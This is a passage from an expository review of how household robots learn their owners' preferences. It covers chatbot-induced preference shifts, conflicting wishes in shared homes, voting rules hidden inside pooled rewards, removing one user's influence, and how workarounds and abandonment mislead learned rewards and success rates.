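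*Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022) argues that we should expect this of social robots in general, because a robot that adapts to people changes how they behave, and new behaviour can lead to new preferences. The argument is based on behavioural science rather than measurements of robot owners.

Asking people about a preference can change it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially when their preference was weak to begin with. An owner who hardly cares when the robot cleans could therefore come to prefer mornings because she once picked them when the robot made her choose. If the robot asks again two months later and gets the same answer, that may be partly because it asked the first time.

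The best measurements come from chatbots. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, by Yaoxi Shi and colleagues, reports a 28-day experiment with 981 people, run with OpenAI. The researchers randomly divided the participants by topic, and the participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the month, they said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. They could choose both.

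| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose an AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The group with impersonal topics used the same chatbot for the same month and hardly changed, so familiarity alone probably doesn't explain the rise in the other two groups. After personal conversations, people also became less willing to turn to a human, so the chatbot was partly replacing other people.

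The loss of participants weakens the experiment's comparison, even though people were assigned to groups at random. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the analysis includes 981, because many dropped out or did not follow the instructions. Among those who remained, 31.6% of the personal group chose an AI at the start, compared with 20.2% of the impersonal group. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large if the groups were about equal in size. The researchers adjusted for people's starting preference and still found a clear effect, but they could not adjust for everything that made people stay.

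It is also unclear whether people's wishes changed or only their beliefs about chatbots. In the same paper's shorter experiments, 70.1% of people assigned to talk with an AI for five minutes chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to talk with a human stranger. People who talked to the AI also found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. Like Ana with her evening runs, they may have wanted the same thing throughout and changed their minds about how to get it.

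A robot that maximises satisfaction would gain from the shift either way. Shi and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose an AI at the end of the month if theirs had often validated their feelings or expressed affection. This is only a correlation, and people who were warming to the chatbot may have prompted such replies. Still, a system that tried many conversational styles and kept those people rated highly could well adopt this one, even if nobody intended it to compete with their friends.

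All of this evidence comes from chatbots, not robots, and it covers what people said they would choose rather than what they later did. A talking social robot might have a similar effect, or a stronger one because it is always in the room. With a robot vacuum, the worst likely outcome is that the owner gets used to less thorough cleaning.

### Keeping influence small

Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far and how fast a system may move people's preferences from a baseline. That baseline is hard to establish because nobody can observe what Rosa would have wanted if she had never owned the robot. A manufacturer could estimate it for groups by randomly giving some homes a robot that learns and others one with fixed behaviour, then asking everyone the same questions about the results they want. A difference between the groups would show that learning had shifted preferences on average, but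 not which owners had changed because of the robot.

Some precautions don't need a baseline. A vacuum robot can plan each run without planning for the next month's ratings, which removes its incentive to change anyone's preferences. A social robot could record who started each conversation and give little weight to the ones it started itself, so that it doesn't mistake the effects of its own suggestions for evidence of what Rosa wants. It could also keep offering her a call to her sister at a fixed minimum rate, whatever it estimates she prefers. Rosa would get a few unwanted offers if she really has come to prefer the robot, but she would also have a regular chance to show that she hasn't.

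## What happens when members of a household want different things?

Rosa lives alone, so her robot has to learn only one person's preferences, even if they change. In a shared home, several people control the same robot, and they may disagree about when it runs, where it goes, who gets reminders and who has to empty it. None of the field studies was designed to measure these disagreements, but several recorded who used the robot and who liked it, and these were not always the same people.

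### Who runs the robot, and who likes it

In the Lausanne diaries, women accounted for 67% of the 178 Roomba runs with a named user, and men for 23%. Men did 14% of the ordinary vacuuming, so the robot may have involved them slightly more, but Fink and colleagues conclude that it did not change who was responsible for cleaning. One mother said she was the only one who used the robot, because it was a vacuum cleaner and her husband never vacuumed.

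The men still rated the robot more highly. Over the five visits, they gave it an average of 4.5 out of 7 for intelligence and 5.2 for usefulness, while the women gave it 3.4 and 4.4. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 15 raters the study was unlikely to detect a real difference of less than about two points. The ratings are therefore weak evidence for or against a difference between men and women.

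Fink's team attributes the gap between women's and men's ratings to what each group was judging. The women mostly rated how well the robot picked up dirt, while the men rated the general idea of a robot that helps with cleaning. If so, the gap may come from use rather than gender, since whoever runs the robot every day sees what it leaves behind. A system that averaged the two ratings would give someone who had mostly watched the robot as much influence as the person who had worked with it. That seems fair for questions about noise, which both people hear, but not for questions about suction.

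The robot fascinated the younger children in Lausanne, while the teenagers tried it only once. In Atlanta, children became the main users in three of the 30 households that Sung and colleagues followed: a boy of 10, a boy of 11, and two sisters of 9 and 12. They emptied the bin, changed the filters and knew more about the maintenance than their parents did. In two of these homes, the parents had let the children run the Roomba as a reward for finishing their homework, and a learning robot could easily have mistaken those runs for a wish for cleaner floors.

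The sisters' household was the one that had stopped ticking anything on Sung and colleagues' checklist by the last visit. Sung and colleagues don't say whether the household stopped using the robot because the girls lost interest. If so, a robot that treated the family as one user would have recorded a sharp change in what the family wanted, even though the parents' wishes may not have changed.

The two teams disagree about whether a robot leads more members of a household to share the cleaning. Sung's team reports that children and men took on more of it, whereas Fink's team saw children help only at the very beginning, when they lifted mats out of the way or put crumbs in front of the robot. Fink's diaries recorded who did each job, so they are better evidence on this point than interviews, but they cover only nine homes.

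Adults in a household don't always know what the others think. Sung's team collected separate ratings because earlier research had found couples who disagreed, for example when the father liked the robot and the mother decided not to use it. At the last visit, household members arranged stickers of their appliances by how pleasant and useful each appliance was, and some said they had learned something new about their spouse or child. If a robot asks one adult what the family wants, that person will be partly guessing.

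People who disagree about a care robot may not live together. Hobbit's older users did not want a companion that replaced human contact, and Vincze and Bajones report, without giving figures, that "secondary users", a term that usually covers relatives and carers, opposed the idea even more. Although both groups objected, a daughter who objects more strongly than her mother could still switch off conversations that her mother enjoys.

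### Taste, authority, privacy and work

Members of a household can disagree without quarreling. *You, Me, and IoT* (2020), which draws on interviews with 13 people in shared American homes, defines interpersonal conflicts as events and actions that weaken relationships. By that definition, a couple who disagree about evening cleaning have no conflict as long as the robot runs while one of them is out, but the robot could cause one by learning a new schedule.

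Differences of taste suit reward learning best, because each person's answers describe what they want for themselves. One woman in Lausanne kept the robot out of her painting room because it spoiled the mood. Another, who lived alone, liked the noises that nearly everyone else found annoying. If these two had shared a flat, they could have traded concessions about where and when the robot ran.

Trading works less well when one person has authority over another. In *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) planned a reminder robot with ten families who had a child aged 7 to 14, and left it with eight of them for about four days. The robot drove to a place such as the dining table and took a picture, which an AI model used to decide whether a reminder was needed. The robot gave 77 reminders, 49 based on its pictures and 28 when somebody checked its screen.

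Parents and children planned the robot's reminders together, but most were for the children. Seven of the ten families chose time limits on activities such as television and video games, although the researchers had encouraged this by offering a list in which 16 of 20 routines centred on children. Parents liked having the robot do the nagging, and several said that their children took it better from the robot. One boy told the robot to shut up when it announced bedtime. Another spent most of his tablet time upstairs instead of in the living room, possibly to avoid its reminders about screen time.

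A child who rejects a bedtime reminder is giving honest evidence of what he wants, but his parents asked for the reminder because he doesn't want to go to bed. If he rejects it every night for a week and they asked for it once, pooling their answers into one reward gives seven against the reminder and one in favour. Ignoring the child altogether would also be a mistake. The robot once reminded a boy about screen time while he and a friend were reading a book, and the boy told it they were reading. A robot can accept a child's correction about what he is doing without letting him cancel the rule.

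Four days is too short to show whether such a robot changes a family's routines, as some of the parents pointed out. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their report underrepresents the children's views. For example, the only explanation of why the boy went upstairs comes from his parent.

Enforcing a rule can also conflict with privacy. One child said the robot's reminders didn't motivate him much because the robot could do nothing to him unless it told his parents. Xu's team suggests involving parents to make reminders more effective, but warns that this shares information within the family. A father who worked at home with sensitive client information put the robot into privacy mode during the day, and parents in two families worried that the robot might photograph young children undressed. Counting preferences seems the wrong way to settle this, because four people liking a camera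 in the living room doesn't mean the fifth has consented to it.

The remaining disputes are over work. In one of the Lausanne homes that adopted the Roomba, the father emptied the bin every evening so that the mother could run the robot the next day. Someone who never empties the bin or clears the floor can honestly say they want the robot to run twice a day. The linear reward treats "ten minutes of tidying" as a single feature, but its weight in a person's answers depends on who will do the tidying, so the robot would have to ask about that too.

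### Counting answers or counting people

A robot may also get more answers from some members of a household than from others. *We Just Use What They Give Us* (Koshy, Park and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the "pilot" who introduces new functions to a smart home from the "passengers" who do not. It notes that the people who configure the devices often end up with more control over them than the rest of the household. A participant in *Control in Context* (2026), a study of how people manage smart homes, said their wife could not change routines that the participant had added in one company's app.

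Suppose Nadia is the pilot in a flat she shares with Omar and Petra. She installed the vacuum robot's app, so the robot's questions go to her phone. It asks her 20 times whether she prefers a morning or an evening run, and she picks the morning every time. Omar and Petra each answer twice, on the robot's screen, and pick the evening both times.

Pooling the answers gives 20 for the morning and 4 for the evening, so the best-fitting reward gap is the natural logarithm of 20/4, or 1.61 in favour of the morning. If each person counts equally, however many answers they gave, the evening has two thirds of the weight and the gap is 0.69 in its favour. The same 24 answers therefore support opposite schedules, depending on how they are weighted. More answers from Nadia would make the pooled estimate more lopsided but no fairer. If she had given 100 instead of 20, the gap would be 3.22.

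Counting people equally ignores how strongly each of them feels. Suppose Nadia teaches an online class in the living room at eight, so the evening run is worse for her than the morning run by 5. It is better by 1.5 each for Omar and Petra, who like a clean floor at bedtime. These add up to −2, so the morning run is better for the household overall. But if the robot asked everyone equally often for years, Omar and Petra would each pick the evening 82% of the time and Nadia less than 1% of the time. The evening would then get 55% of the answers, and the pooled reward would favour it by 0.19.

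This happens because the choice model barely distinguishes strong preferences from very strong ones. Nadia already gives the same answer almost every time, and a gap of 50 instead of 5 would hardly change that. The original count of 20 to 4 favored the morning, but only because Nadia had the app. If Petra had installed it and answered most of the questions, the robot would have vacuumed during Nadia's class.

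Adding up the rewards assumes that a gap of 1 means the same for all three people, which their choices can't establish. In Jeon and colleagues' formula, the reward always appears multiplied by β, the person's reliability, so someone with a mild preference who answers carefully can look the same as someone with a strong preference who answers carelessly. Nadia's answers therefore can't show whether she minds the noise a great deal or just pays attention to the questions.

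### The voting rule inside a pooled reward

When there are more than two options, whose preference wins can depend on which options are included. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2023 that a system which fits a single reward to comparisons from people who differ in ways it can't see will rank the options by Borda count, if people compare every pair equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others, averaged over all of them.

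If every option is compared with every other equally often, a fitted Bradley-Terry model's rewards rank the options in order of their wins. This is because, at the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each option as it actually had, and an option with a higher reward must have more predicted wins.

Suppose the robot in the flat can also run in the afternoon or at midnight, and the three rank the times like this:

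| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | Evening | Morning | Afternoon | Midnight |
| Petra | Evening | Morning | Afternoon | Midnight |
| Nadia | Morning | Afternoon | Midnight | Evening |

Each of the three members compares all six pairs of times once and always answers according to their own ranking. Each time therefore appears in nine of the 18 answers. The morning wins seven of its nine comparisons, the evening six, the afternoon four and midnight one. The pooled reward puts the morning ahead of the evening by about 0.45, although two of the three members prefer the evening. If the robot had asked only about morning and evening, the evening would have won by two to one, so including the afternoon and midnight changed the result even though nobody ranked either first.

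This also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If Nadia really liked the evening second best and said so, the evening would win eight of its nine comparisons and the robot would run then. By claiming that she prefers even midnight to the evening, she gets the morning instead.

The Borda count is a defensible way for flatmates to decide. It tends to pick options that nobody hates, and everyone here ranks the morning first or second. But the designer may not know that the robot is using it. A robot that chooses its questions to learn as much as possible won't ask about every pair equally often, so its pooled reward may not match the Borda count. When the two differ, the robot follows a voting rule that nobody chose and that depends on which questions it asks.

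Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a spread of possible rewards for each option instead of a single number. A wide spread may mean that the answers come from people who want different things. The spread should be wide for the evening run in this flat. The robot could then find out who is answering, but it would still need a way to decide between the household members' conflicting wishes.

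### A reward for each person

One way to model each person's preferences separately is to give each of them a latent variable, a short hidden description that the system infers from that person's answers and feeds into a shared reward model. This lets the robot use what it has learned from other homes. Suppose a company knows that half its customers are evening people, who pick the evening 73% of the time, and half are morning people, who pick it 27% of the time. Omar's two evening answers then raise the probability that he is an evening person from 50% to 88%.

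Kim and colleagues compared this approach with their own, which learns a small number of representative rewards. Their system works in a loop:

1. It assigns each user to the reward that best predicts that user's ratings.
2. It refits each reward, mainly to the users assigned to it. Everyone else gets a small weight, so that a group of two or three people does not lead the fit astray.
3. It repeats both steps, and then trains one way of behaving for each reward.

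They tested it with 30 scripted users, who each rated 50 or 100 short clips of simulated walking and running machines as good or bad. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, such as stability and energy use. They then scored the resulting behaviour by each user's weights and reported the average score, the average for the worst-off 30% of users, and the geometric mean, which penalises unequal results.

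With error-free ratings, three or five rewards did better on all three measures than a single pooled reward, a separate reward for each user, or latent variables. This largely held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the ratings. The pooled reward had to fit contradictory ratings, while separate rewards and latent variables had too few ratings per person. Some users still did poorly. On a simulated four-legged machine, the worst-off 30% averaged 0.17 out of 1, compared with 0.47 for all users, across runs with two, three and five rewards.

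These results support grouping similar customers from many homes, but a single household is a harder case. Fifty ratings per person is far more than Omar and Petra gave. The scripted users also never changed their minds, and each received behaviour trained for their own group, whereas Nadia, Omar and Petra share one floor. A company could use the method to learn that Nadia belongs with customers who want quiet evenings, but she and her flatmates would still have to agree on a time. The method would be more useful for things a robot can do differently for each person, such as how close it comes or how much it talks.

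At home, the robot may also have to guess who gave each answer. If Nadia picks the morning nine times out of ten, Petra picks the evening nine times out of ten, and they use the robot equally often, then an anonymous press for an evening run has a 90% probability of being Petra's. But if Nadia comes to prefer evenings, a robot that guesses this way will hardly detect the change, because it will attribute her new choices to Petra. Recognising faces or voices would help, but it would reduce privacy somewhat and introduce other errors. Xu's robot mistook a daughter for her mother and gave her the wrong reminder.

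### Rules for deciding

Even if all three people's rewards were known, the robot would still need a rule for combining them. The next table applies five rules to the choice between morning and evening runs over 30 days. A morning run counts as 0 for everyone. An evening run counts as +1.5 each for Omar and Petra and −5 for Nadia, based on the earlier gaps.

| Rule | Evening runs | Omar and Petra, each | Nadia | Main weakness |
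|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote every day | 30 | +45 | −150 | The same person loses every time |
| Each chooses in turn | 20 | +30 | −100 | It ignores how much people mind |
| Highest total | 0 | 0 | 0 | It needs a common scale and rewards exaggeration |
| Best result for whoever does worst | 0 | 0 | 0 | One person's objection can outweigh any number of wishes |
| Whoever installed the app decides | 0 for Nadia, 30 for Petra | 0 or +45 | 0 or −150 | It depends on who set up the robot |

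Taking turns seems the most natural rule for flatmates, and it doesn't require the robot to estimate anyone's feelings, but it is a poor way to decide a child's bedtime or camera use. A robot might do better to find out why people disagree before it applies a rule. If Nadia teaches only on Tuesdays and Thursdays, keeping those evenings quiet gives Omar and Petra most of what they want without Nadia giving up anything, an option that a vote on "morning or evening" would never reveal.

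### Taking back what one person taught

The robot may also need to discard one person's input, for example if Nadia moves out or Omar discovers that a visitor spent the weekend teaching it bad habits. The simple Bayesian arithmetic for reward weights gives the same result whatever order the answers come in, so the robot can delete that person's answers and recalculate, if it recorded who gave them. Deletion is harder when corrections retrain the robot's control system directly.

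In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) tested this with scripted users who took turns correcting a simulated delivery robot and a simulated arm. After each session of ten attempts, the system retrained the robot on a mix of new corrections, older ones and its original demonstrations. To find out what a robot should be like after one user is removed, they reran the whole history without that user. Nobody could do this in a real home, because the remaining people would have to repeat weeks of corrections to a different robot.

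When users corrected the robot by taking over the controls, a log of the training sessions was enough to undo one person's influence. Repeating everyone else's sessions in their original order brought the robot as close to the target as random variation in training allowed. Deleting the person's data and retraining on the rest all at once did not bring it as close, mainly because this lost the order of the sessions. On the delivery task, the robot retrained this way ended up 1.3 times as far from the target as random variation would explain.

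None of the methods tested worked fully when users only nudged the robot. Suppose Nadia has taught a robot to hurry, so it moves at a speed of 10. Omar wants it to stop but can push it only 30% of the way there, so the log records a speed of 7 as his correction. Without Nadia's teaching, the robot might have moved at 4, and the same push would have slowed it to 2.8. Deleting Nadia's records therefore leaves some of her influence in Omar's. Pushing a robot arm aside is probably closer to nudging than to taking over.

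When a robot stops learning from one person and continues with others, it loses most of the habits it learned from that person, but some can remain. In one test, the delivery robot used a harmful user's preferred route 66 percentage points more often than it would have if they had never met. After eight more rounds with people who all preferred the other route, the excess was still 10 points, because the system kept reusing the harmful user's old corrections. Deleting those corrections reduced the excess to 1 point.

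The log was less useful for working out who had taught the robot something. When one of three users was clearly harmful, the log identified that person in 85 to 95% of runs. With six ordinary users, though, elaborate replays ranked their influence no better than counting each person's corrections, and both methods' rankings agreed only weakly with the true one. Pathak and Krishna also point out that the log is a privacy risk, since it contains data about the person who asked for removal.

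After removing someone who has left, the household still has to decide what the robot should keep. If Nadia taught the robot to stay away from the stairs, Omar and Petra may want it to remember that after she leaves. She could reasonably ask to have recordings of her voice or movements deleted, but it is much less clear that she should be able to withdraw a safety lesson that others now rely on.

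### Who should have the last word?

Separate rewards, voting rules and removal all leave open whose wishes should count, and on which questions. The simplest answer is to follow the owner's wishes. The owner is responsible for repairs and for whatever the robot breaks, and the robot's behaviour is easier to predict when one person is in charge. A robot that gave everyone equal influence could let a four-year-old cancel the ban on going near the stairs. Parents also have duties that a count of preferences would override, as with the boy and his bedtime.

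But "owner" may only mean the person who installed the app or the one who pays. Hobbit's users said they would rather rent such a robot than buy it. If a daughter pays the rent, giving the customer control would put her in charge of a robot her mother lives with, even though her mother may want different things from it. A mother who can still make her own decisions has a stronger claim than her daughter to decide whether the robot talks to her at breakfast. If she has dementia, someone else may need to decide some things for her, but not necessarily everything.

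A robot also affects people in the home who never chose it. Sung and colleagues use the term "non-users" for people who don't run the robot regularly but still have dealings with it. They hear the noise, trip over the charger and may appear in the pictures, yet a system that learns only from commands has almost no data on them. Children and dependent parents usually can't leave to avoid the robot, as a guest could. A partner who controls the app could also use the robot's camera to watch the other partner, and giving the owner more accurate control would make that worse.

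It seems sensible, then, to divide authority by subject instead of giving it all to one person. Adults who share a home could negotiate the schedule, parents could set safety limits for children, and each person could refuse to let the robot film them or enter their bedroom. Anyone in the room could stop the robot from moving. These are value judgements, and none of the field studies tested them.

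The last of these rights can cause problems in practice. A child could use the stop button to escape bedtime reminders, and a confused patient could stop a robot that was bringing medicine. Pressing the button should probably pause the robot's tasks rather than cancel them. The robot should also be able to obey a command without treating it as a lasting preference. If Petra's visiting brother switches off the vacuum at eight because he wants to talk, it should stop, but it shouldn't infer anything about when the residents want the floor cleaned after he has gone home.

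## What do workarounds and abandonment tell a learner?

Besides pressing the stop button, people in the field studies dealt with a robot's failings by clearing the floor, closing doors or leaving the robot on its charger. A learning robot that treated these actions as implicit feedback would often draw the wrong conclusion, because people were responding to what the robot couldn't do.

### What people did for their robots

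A workaround is a change people make to their home, their routine or the robot to make up for what the robot cannot do. Forlizzi and DiSalvo described this in a 2006 study of Roombas in American homes. Sung and colleagues credit that study with showing how people removed obstacles to help the robot.

On the first day, Sung's participants followed the Roomba around, picking up wires and removing rugs. In the following weeks they folded rugs, cleared clutter and blocked the robot's way with toy cars and other everyday objects, all of which they had to repeat for every run. Some changes were permanent, such as putting a book under a lamp that the robot got stuck on or cutting the tassels off a rug. By the sixth month, quickly folding the rugs and putting away the wires had become a habit.

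Throughout Fink and colleagues' six-month study, the man in Lausanne who ran his robot every day put his coffee table on the sofa and moved the chairs before each run. In the first days he had often come home to find the robot stuck, and each time he fixed the cause.

Newer robots still need this help. For *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*, Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues (2021) interviewed 27 people in 24 Danish households, most of whom owned robots that also mop or mow. Owners had removed door thresholds, fixed furniture to walls and bought longer legs for a sofa. All 13 households with a robotic lawnmower had altered the garden, for example by sinking a trampoline into the ground, removing flower beds or putting up a fence to keep the mower out of a lake. The robots only vacuumed or mowed, so their owners had to do the preparation and maintenance. Most of the robots ran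 more often than people had cleaned or mowed by hand, so that work came up more often too.

Researchers also use workarounds. Vincze and Bajones laid ramps for the care robot Hobbit and taped some of them down, though they say users would certainly not want the tape there permanently. A system that learned from Hobbit's trips around those homes would have learned in homes that the robot's developers had altered.

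### Reading preferences from a room

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, gave robots a way to learn from a room as they find it. If a vase stands unbroken where someone has been walking about for a long time, that person has probably taken care not to knock it over. A robot can infer this even if nobody mentions the vase. The method works like this:

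1. Start with a possible reward function for the person, whom the paper calls Alice.
2. Work out how Alice might have behaved under that reward before the robot arrived.
3. Add up the probabilities of all the pasts that end with the room as it is now.
4. Adjust the reward to make that total as large as possible.

In symbols, the total is

P(room | reward) = the sum of P(past | reward) over every past that ends in this room

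The robot then adds what it has inferred to the reward for its own task. In small simulated worlds, it learned to walk around the vase, and it learned to pick apples because it had found some in a basket. It broke a vase that stood far from any route Alice would have taken, because an unbroken vase there was no evidence that she had been careful.

One of these tests shows why workarounds are a problem. Alice had used one of her two batteries to keep a toy train running. The method inferred that she wanted the train to run, but also that she didn't want batteries, because the two explanations fit the evidence almost equally well. A folded rug is ambiguous in the same way, because the household may like it folded or may only want the robot to get across the floor.

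Like Jeon and colleagues' version, the method assumes that the household arranged the room before the robot arrived. Six months after delivery, it could mistake workarounds for the robot, such as bare floors, folded rugs and lamps standing on books, for the household's tastes. This error could get worse with time. Shah and colleagues found that an unbroken vase counts as stronger evidence when the method assumes a longer past, so a workaround kept up for a year could look like a very firm preference.

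Recording the home before the robot arrives would be a less reliable remedy for a replacement robot, because the home would already be arranged for the previous one. The Danish households typically replaced their robots after several years, and one owner had designed the house to suit a robot. If owners had removed flower beds to help their old lawnmower, a system learning from the garden could wrongly infer that they dislike flower beds.

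Looking at the floor between runs would help more. Suppose a household is equally likely to prefer bare floors or to clear them only for the robot, and that the floor is clear for 90% of runs either way. A robot that looks only during runs can't tell which is true. Between runs, suppose the floor is clear 90% of the time if the household prefers it bare, but only 20% of the time if clearing it is a workaround. Seeing clutter once between runs then raises the probability of a workaround from 50% to 89%, and seeing it again on another day raises it to 98%. However, the robot would need to use its camera when it isn't cleaning, which some households would reasonably refuse.

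Robots that put things away could do more damage if they misjudged a preference, because they would act on the mistake. *EgoAsk* describes observing arrangements as one way for household robots to learn how people organise their belongings, and *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) provides a benchmark for this.

A robot that learned this way in the Lausanne man's flat could put his coffee table on the sofa every day. It might avoid the mistake if it also learned how he used the table, a kind of knowledge that *EgoAsk* (2026) also covers.

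*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) describes a system that consults a language model when it is unsure where an object belongs. That probably wouldn't help here, because the system would have little reason to be unsure about a table that goes on the sofa before every run. Meng and Carreno-Medrano (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, distinguish four reasons for an arrangement: things fit well there, people use them often, they belong with related things, or most people would expect to find them there. Separating the reasons is a clear improvement on copying the arrangement, but the four don't include making way for a robot, which a designer could add as a fifth.

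### Avoided rooms and early stops

A robot's cleaning map shows where it has been, but people had very different reasons for keeping it out of a room.

| Where the robot didn't go | Why | What might change this |
|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms in Lausanne | People feared that wet spots would damage it | Evidence that it can cope with water |
| A bathroom in Denmark | It could get in but not out again | A robot that can get out |
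| Rooms with Persian carpets | The owner feared it would leave marks | A trial that leaves none |
| A painting room | It spoiled the mood | Probably nothing |

The first and third rows depend on what people believe about the robot. If an owner values a clean bathroom at 2 and a damaged robot at −20, and thinks a run has a 15% chance of damaging the robot, the run is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to her. The choice model predicts that she will allow the run 27% of the time, compared with 88% if she learned that there was no risk. A robot that ignored her belief would conclude that she doesn't want the bathroom cleaned.

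*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) estimates beliefs and preferences together and tests the method in a simple grid world. It also notes that a few actions often fit several combinations of beliefs and preferences. Telling the owner that the robot is waterproof and seeing whether she opens the bathroom door would help distinguish between these combinations, while more bathroom data of the same kind would not help much.

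Even a physical barrier can suit one household and annoy another. Two of the Lausanne homes had door sills that the robot couldn't cross. One family found the robot less useful because of this, while a woman in the other home saw hers as an easy way to keep the robot in the kitchen.

Early stops are just as hard to interpret. A third of the timed Roomba runs in Lausanne lasted 15 minutes or less, which Fink and colleagues attribute to people stopping the robot by hand before it could finish and return to its charger. Many had expected it to pass over each spot only once and to finish sooner than they could with an ordinary vacuum, so some may have stopped it because they thought it was done. Most also found the noise annoying when they were at home, and some worried about damage.

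Suppose people stop a robot ten times, six because the crumbs are gone, three because of the noise, and one because it is about to damage a rug. A learner that treats every stop as an objection to the rest of the run will shorten its runs. Shorter runs suit the people whose crumbs are gone and help a little with the noise, but they don't protect the rug if the robot reaches it in the first minute.

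### What a success rate leaves out

Workarounds also make a robot look better than it is. A vacuum robot might complete 60% of its runs in an untouched room and 95% in a room someone has prepared. If the household prepares the room for 80% of runs, the logged success rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%.

At five runs a week and ten minutes per preparation, the household spends about 35 hours a year preparing for the robot. Each preparation raises the chance of success by 35 percentage points, so every additional successful run takes about 29 minutes of tidying. People in Lausanne usually took 20 to 30 minutes to vacuum by hand. This comparison is a little unfair to the robot, since people also have to clear the floor for an ordinary vacuum cleaner. But a manufacturer that saw only the 88% figure would have no reason to make the comparison.

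The logged success rate can even rise when the robot gets worse. Suppose a software update lowers the robot's success rate to 40% in a room nobody has prepared, and the household responds by preparing the room before 95% of runs. The logged success rate rises to 92%, so a company that chose between the two versions by their logs would keep the worse one.

*Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children* (2026) warns that "invisible human compensation" may keep a system looking intelligent. It proposes counting people's labour as part of the system's performance and asking who does it. The study covers smart-home devices rather than robots that learn rewards, but its proposal would fit easily into the linear reward, which could have one feature for tidying and another for rescuing the robot.

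Take two households that both value a clean floor at 2 and mind having to free a stuck robot at 4. Ten minutes of tidying costs the first household 0.5 and the second 2.5. If every failed run leaves the robot stuck and the floor dirty, their options are worth:

| | Tidy, then run | Run without tidying | Leave it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First household | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Second household | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |

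The first household will usually tidy up and run the robot, and the second will usually leave it off. A robot that completed 90% of its runs in an untouched room would be worth 1.4 to each household, but a learner without features for tidying and rescues would infer that the second cares less about clean floors.

Measuring the effort is harder than adding it to the formula. A robot could compare pictures of the floor before and after someone prepares it, but they would show only what had moved, not how much the person minded moving it. The robot would probably have to ask whoever does the tidying.

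### Why people refused or gave up

Non-use means refusing a robot from the start or giving it up later. De Graaf and colleagues concluded that enjoyment matters early and usefulness later. If so, a robot should learn different things from early and late non-use. Someone who gives up in the first week may never have found out whether the robot was useful.

The man in Atlanta who said he wouldn't tidy up for a robot, and stopped using it when he had to, resembles the second household in the example. Another household that Sung and colleagues followed was satisfied with how well the Roomba cleaned but gave up on it after five months because it kept breaking down. Participants had expected it to be as durable as the vacuum cleaner it replaced, and some had kept their ordinary vacuum cleaners for more than ten years. If a learner treated that household's disuse of the robot as a choice against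 cleaning, it would lower its estimate of how much they valued the one thing they liked.

Only one of Hobbit's 18 users quit the trial. The robot had started to move out of its docking station without reason or explanation, and after the second time the user no longer felt safe. Over a trial of about three weeks, two unexplained movements would hardly affect an average score. Vincze and Bajones found that users accepted navigation that worked 98% of the time, and generally understood failures and were willing to help if the robot reported what had gone wrong. A reward function for a large robot therefore needs a feature for unexplained movement, probably with a heavy weight.

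Some refusals have little to do with how the robot behaves. One participant in Lausanne believed nobody could clean as well as she could and accepted no help from her husband, a cleaning service or the robot. No change to the robot's route would have persuaded her. By contrast, a student who still had de Graaf's talking rabbit after six months had tried most of its programs and was getting bored. A new program might have kept her interested, but learning more accurately about the old ones probably wouldn't have.

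People can also stop using a robot because they forget about it. Some of Sung's participants hid the charger behind a sofa or in an unused room because they didn't want a vacuum cleaner on display, and then forgot to run the robot. One household solved this by putting the charger under a table next to the front door, where they would notice it on their way out. Moving a charger can therefore change how often a robot runs even if nobody's wishes have changed.

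### Asking why, and allowing for silence

The simplest way to interpret an ambiguous stop is to ask the person about it straight away. The robot's screen could offer "finished", "too loud", "be careful here" and "just for now". If nobody answers, the robot should stay stopped but learn little from the stop. To avoid annoying people, it could ask only when the answer would change what it does next, for example after a third stop beside the same rug.

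A learner also needs a model of what it means when an owner makes no corrections. Suppose 80% of owners are content and correct the robot in one week out of ten, while the other 20% have given up on corrections and correct it in only one week out of a hundred. After eight weeks without a correction, the probability that an owner has given up rises from 20% to 35%. A learner that counted each week without a correction as approval would instead become more confident that the owner was content.

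This calculation depends on the two correction rates, which a company can't get from its logs alone because it doesn't know which owners have given up. It would have to ask some owners, including some who have stopped using the robot altogether and send no more data. Their missing data can bias a learned reward just as it biases average ratings.

A company could keep questioning people who quit, as Fink's team did, perhaps with a short questionnaire. If 30 of 100 households quit and ten of them reply, counting each reply three times would restore the quitters' share of the data. That works only if the ten who replied resemble the 20 who didn't, and the angriest people may be the least likely to answer. The company could phone a few of those who didn't reply, and it should ask everyone on delivery whether it may contact them later.

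The company should ask people who quit using the robot why they stopped, whether they still want help with the floors and what would have to change for them to start again, instead of asking whether they liked it.

### When the extra work is welcome

Some people were glad to adapt. The US National Science Foundation reports that, in a year-long study by Forlizzi, some households thought a robot that could clean under furniture was worth the effort of keeping clutter off the floor. Most participants in Lausanne said the Roomba had made them more aware of their clutter and encouraged them to tidy up. One mother there bought covers for the television cables, which had annoyed her long before the robot arrived.

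The Danish owners also thought the exchange was worthwhile. One of them hated vacuuming but found it satisfying to clean out a clogged robot, because it visibly worked better afterwards. A learner that assumed this owner disliked the time spent cleaning the robot would have been wrong. Even a couple who had a robot for only ten days began to take it into account when looking for a new flat.

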